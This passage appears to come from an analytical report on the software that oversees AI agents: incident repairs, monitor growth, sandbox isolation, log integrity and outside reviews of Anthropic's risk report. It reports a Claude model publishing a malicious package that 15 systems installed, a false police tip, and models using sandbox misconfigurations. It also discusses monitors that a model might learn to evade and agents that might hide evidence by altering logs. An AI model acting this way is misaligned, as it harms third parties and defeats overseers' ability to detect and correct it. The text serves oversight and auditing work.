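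Claude Code's half a million lines had little to do with this fault, since a tiny program can also ship with a source map. A few lines in a release script could search the package for source maps and stop the release if they found one. The fault came back after the 2025 repair, which suggests that the repair didn't include such a check or that somebody later removed or bypassed it. Owners who delete old checks to keep a program small therefore need to know which past failure each one prevents.

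A more serious packaging failure occurred during one of the four cybersecurity incidents, when a Claude model published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner, according to Fortune (2026). A program that checks untrusted software has to handle that software, so it needs isolation at least as strong as any other program's. An auditor also has to check which outside packages the scanner can install without approval.

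### Causes and repairs

| Failure | Main cause | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's outage | A rule that didn't match the code, and no check for this | Added checks, tests and staged rollout |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents | A wrong setting, and no live monitor on those runs | Added a live blocking monitor and wider monitoring |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Internet access allowed as standard practice | Ended the practice |
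| False police tip | An incomplete rule and slow detection | Turned off live internet access |
| Faulty training environments | Too many to vet, wrong settings and untidy code | Replaced the software and added a specification |
| Exposure of Claude Code's source | A mistake in packaging a release | New measures, not described |

The training environments are the only case in which the company itself named accumulated code as a problem. This probably understates the effect of complexity, because "wrong setting" and "human error" describe the last step before a failure. People are more likely to choose a wrong setting when there are hundreds of settings in several places. CrowdStrike's outage came from one wrong number, but programmers would have been less likely to make that mistake in a simpler design.

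Smaller programs might have prevented some of these failures, but not all of them. A smaller program would not have helped with the false tip or the institute's tests. In the cybersecurity incidents, a smaller monitor would have missed just as much if nobody had connected it. A simpler design might have prevented CrowdStrike's outage, and simpler training software would probably have had fewer faults.

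Most of the repairs made the software larger. Of the nine measures CrowdStrike lists, eight add a check, a test or a control, and the other corrects the number of values. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions during tests, then a modified version for training, where a model might learn to evade the original. Some training environments still need another version. One round of incidents therefore led to at least two variants of the monitor, and somebody has to maintain and audit each one. Incidents make oversight software grow, as Lehman's theory would suggest.

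The exceptions mostly remove access rather than code. After finding the false tip and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This was a strong response, since Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the harm from these cases as minimal. In a wider security effort that began in April, the company also blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, retired old configurations and shared services, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems.

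Removing access makes an audit easier, because the auditor no longer has to work out what an agent might do on the internet or whether a monitor would notice. It also takes away useful abilities, such as running tests that need real websites, and employees will eventually ask for exceptions. Even removing things took a lot of work. The April effort took about 150 product engineers away from their usual jobs, and product teams paused most new features.

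### What incident reports leave out

Failures that nobody notices go unreported. None of the organisations affected by the first three cybersecurity incidents, including a security company, had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents again, which is weak evidence that it would have found any others. The searchers already knew what those four looked like, and a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

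*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of risks from chemical and biological weapons. Another commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a section titled "An instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

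The agents in these incidents have so far left plenty of traces in their reasoning and in logs, but Rein warns that agents may start to hide the evidence. If an agent could alter those records, or make the program that displays them show something false, people would see a normal run. Rein therefore argues that companies should treat the software that records and displays an agent's activity as critical to security. An auditor would then have to include the log collector and the log viewer in the trusted computing base for any claim that people would notice misbehaviour.

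Incident reports also give little evidence of how often the software works. In a partial exception, Anthropic searched recent tests run inside its own sandbox software and found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. This fits its earlier experience that standard isolation holds up better than the custom parts around it. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from these findings without the number of attempts.

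Researchers also cannot compare failure rates between large and small monitors, because companies seldom publish the code or even its length. Outsiders know the approximate size of Claude Code only because of the packaging error. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its offline monitoring, sandboxes, blocking classifiers and reviews of code changes. An auditor would also need to know how much code each control contains and which controls share a process.

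Outside reviews can fill some of the gaps, within limits set by the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of the report for METR. They relied on that document alone and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data from Anthropic. Anthropic could still redact such information, but METR could disclose those redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

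After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their review but kept all their conclusions. They had less access than Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators, and they expected the terms of future reviews to be different. In the later review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An auditor can't use that finding to judge whether the monitoring code is sound, because it concerns what the models can do.
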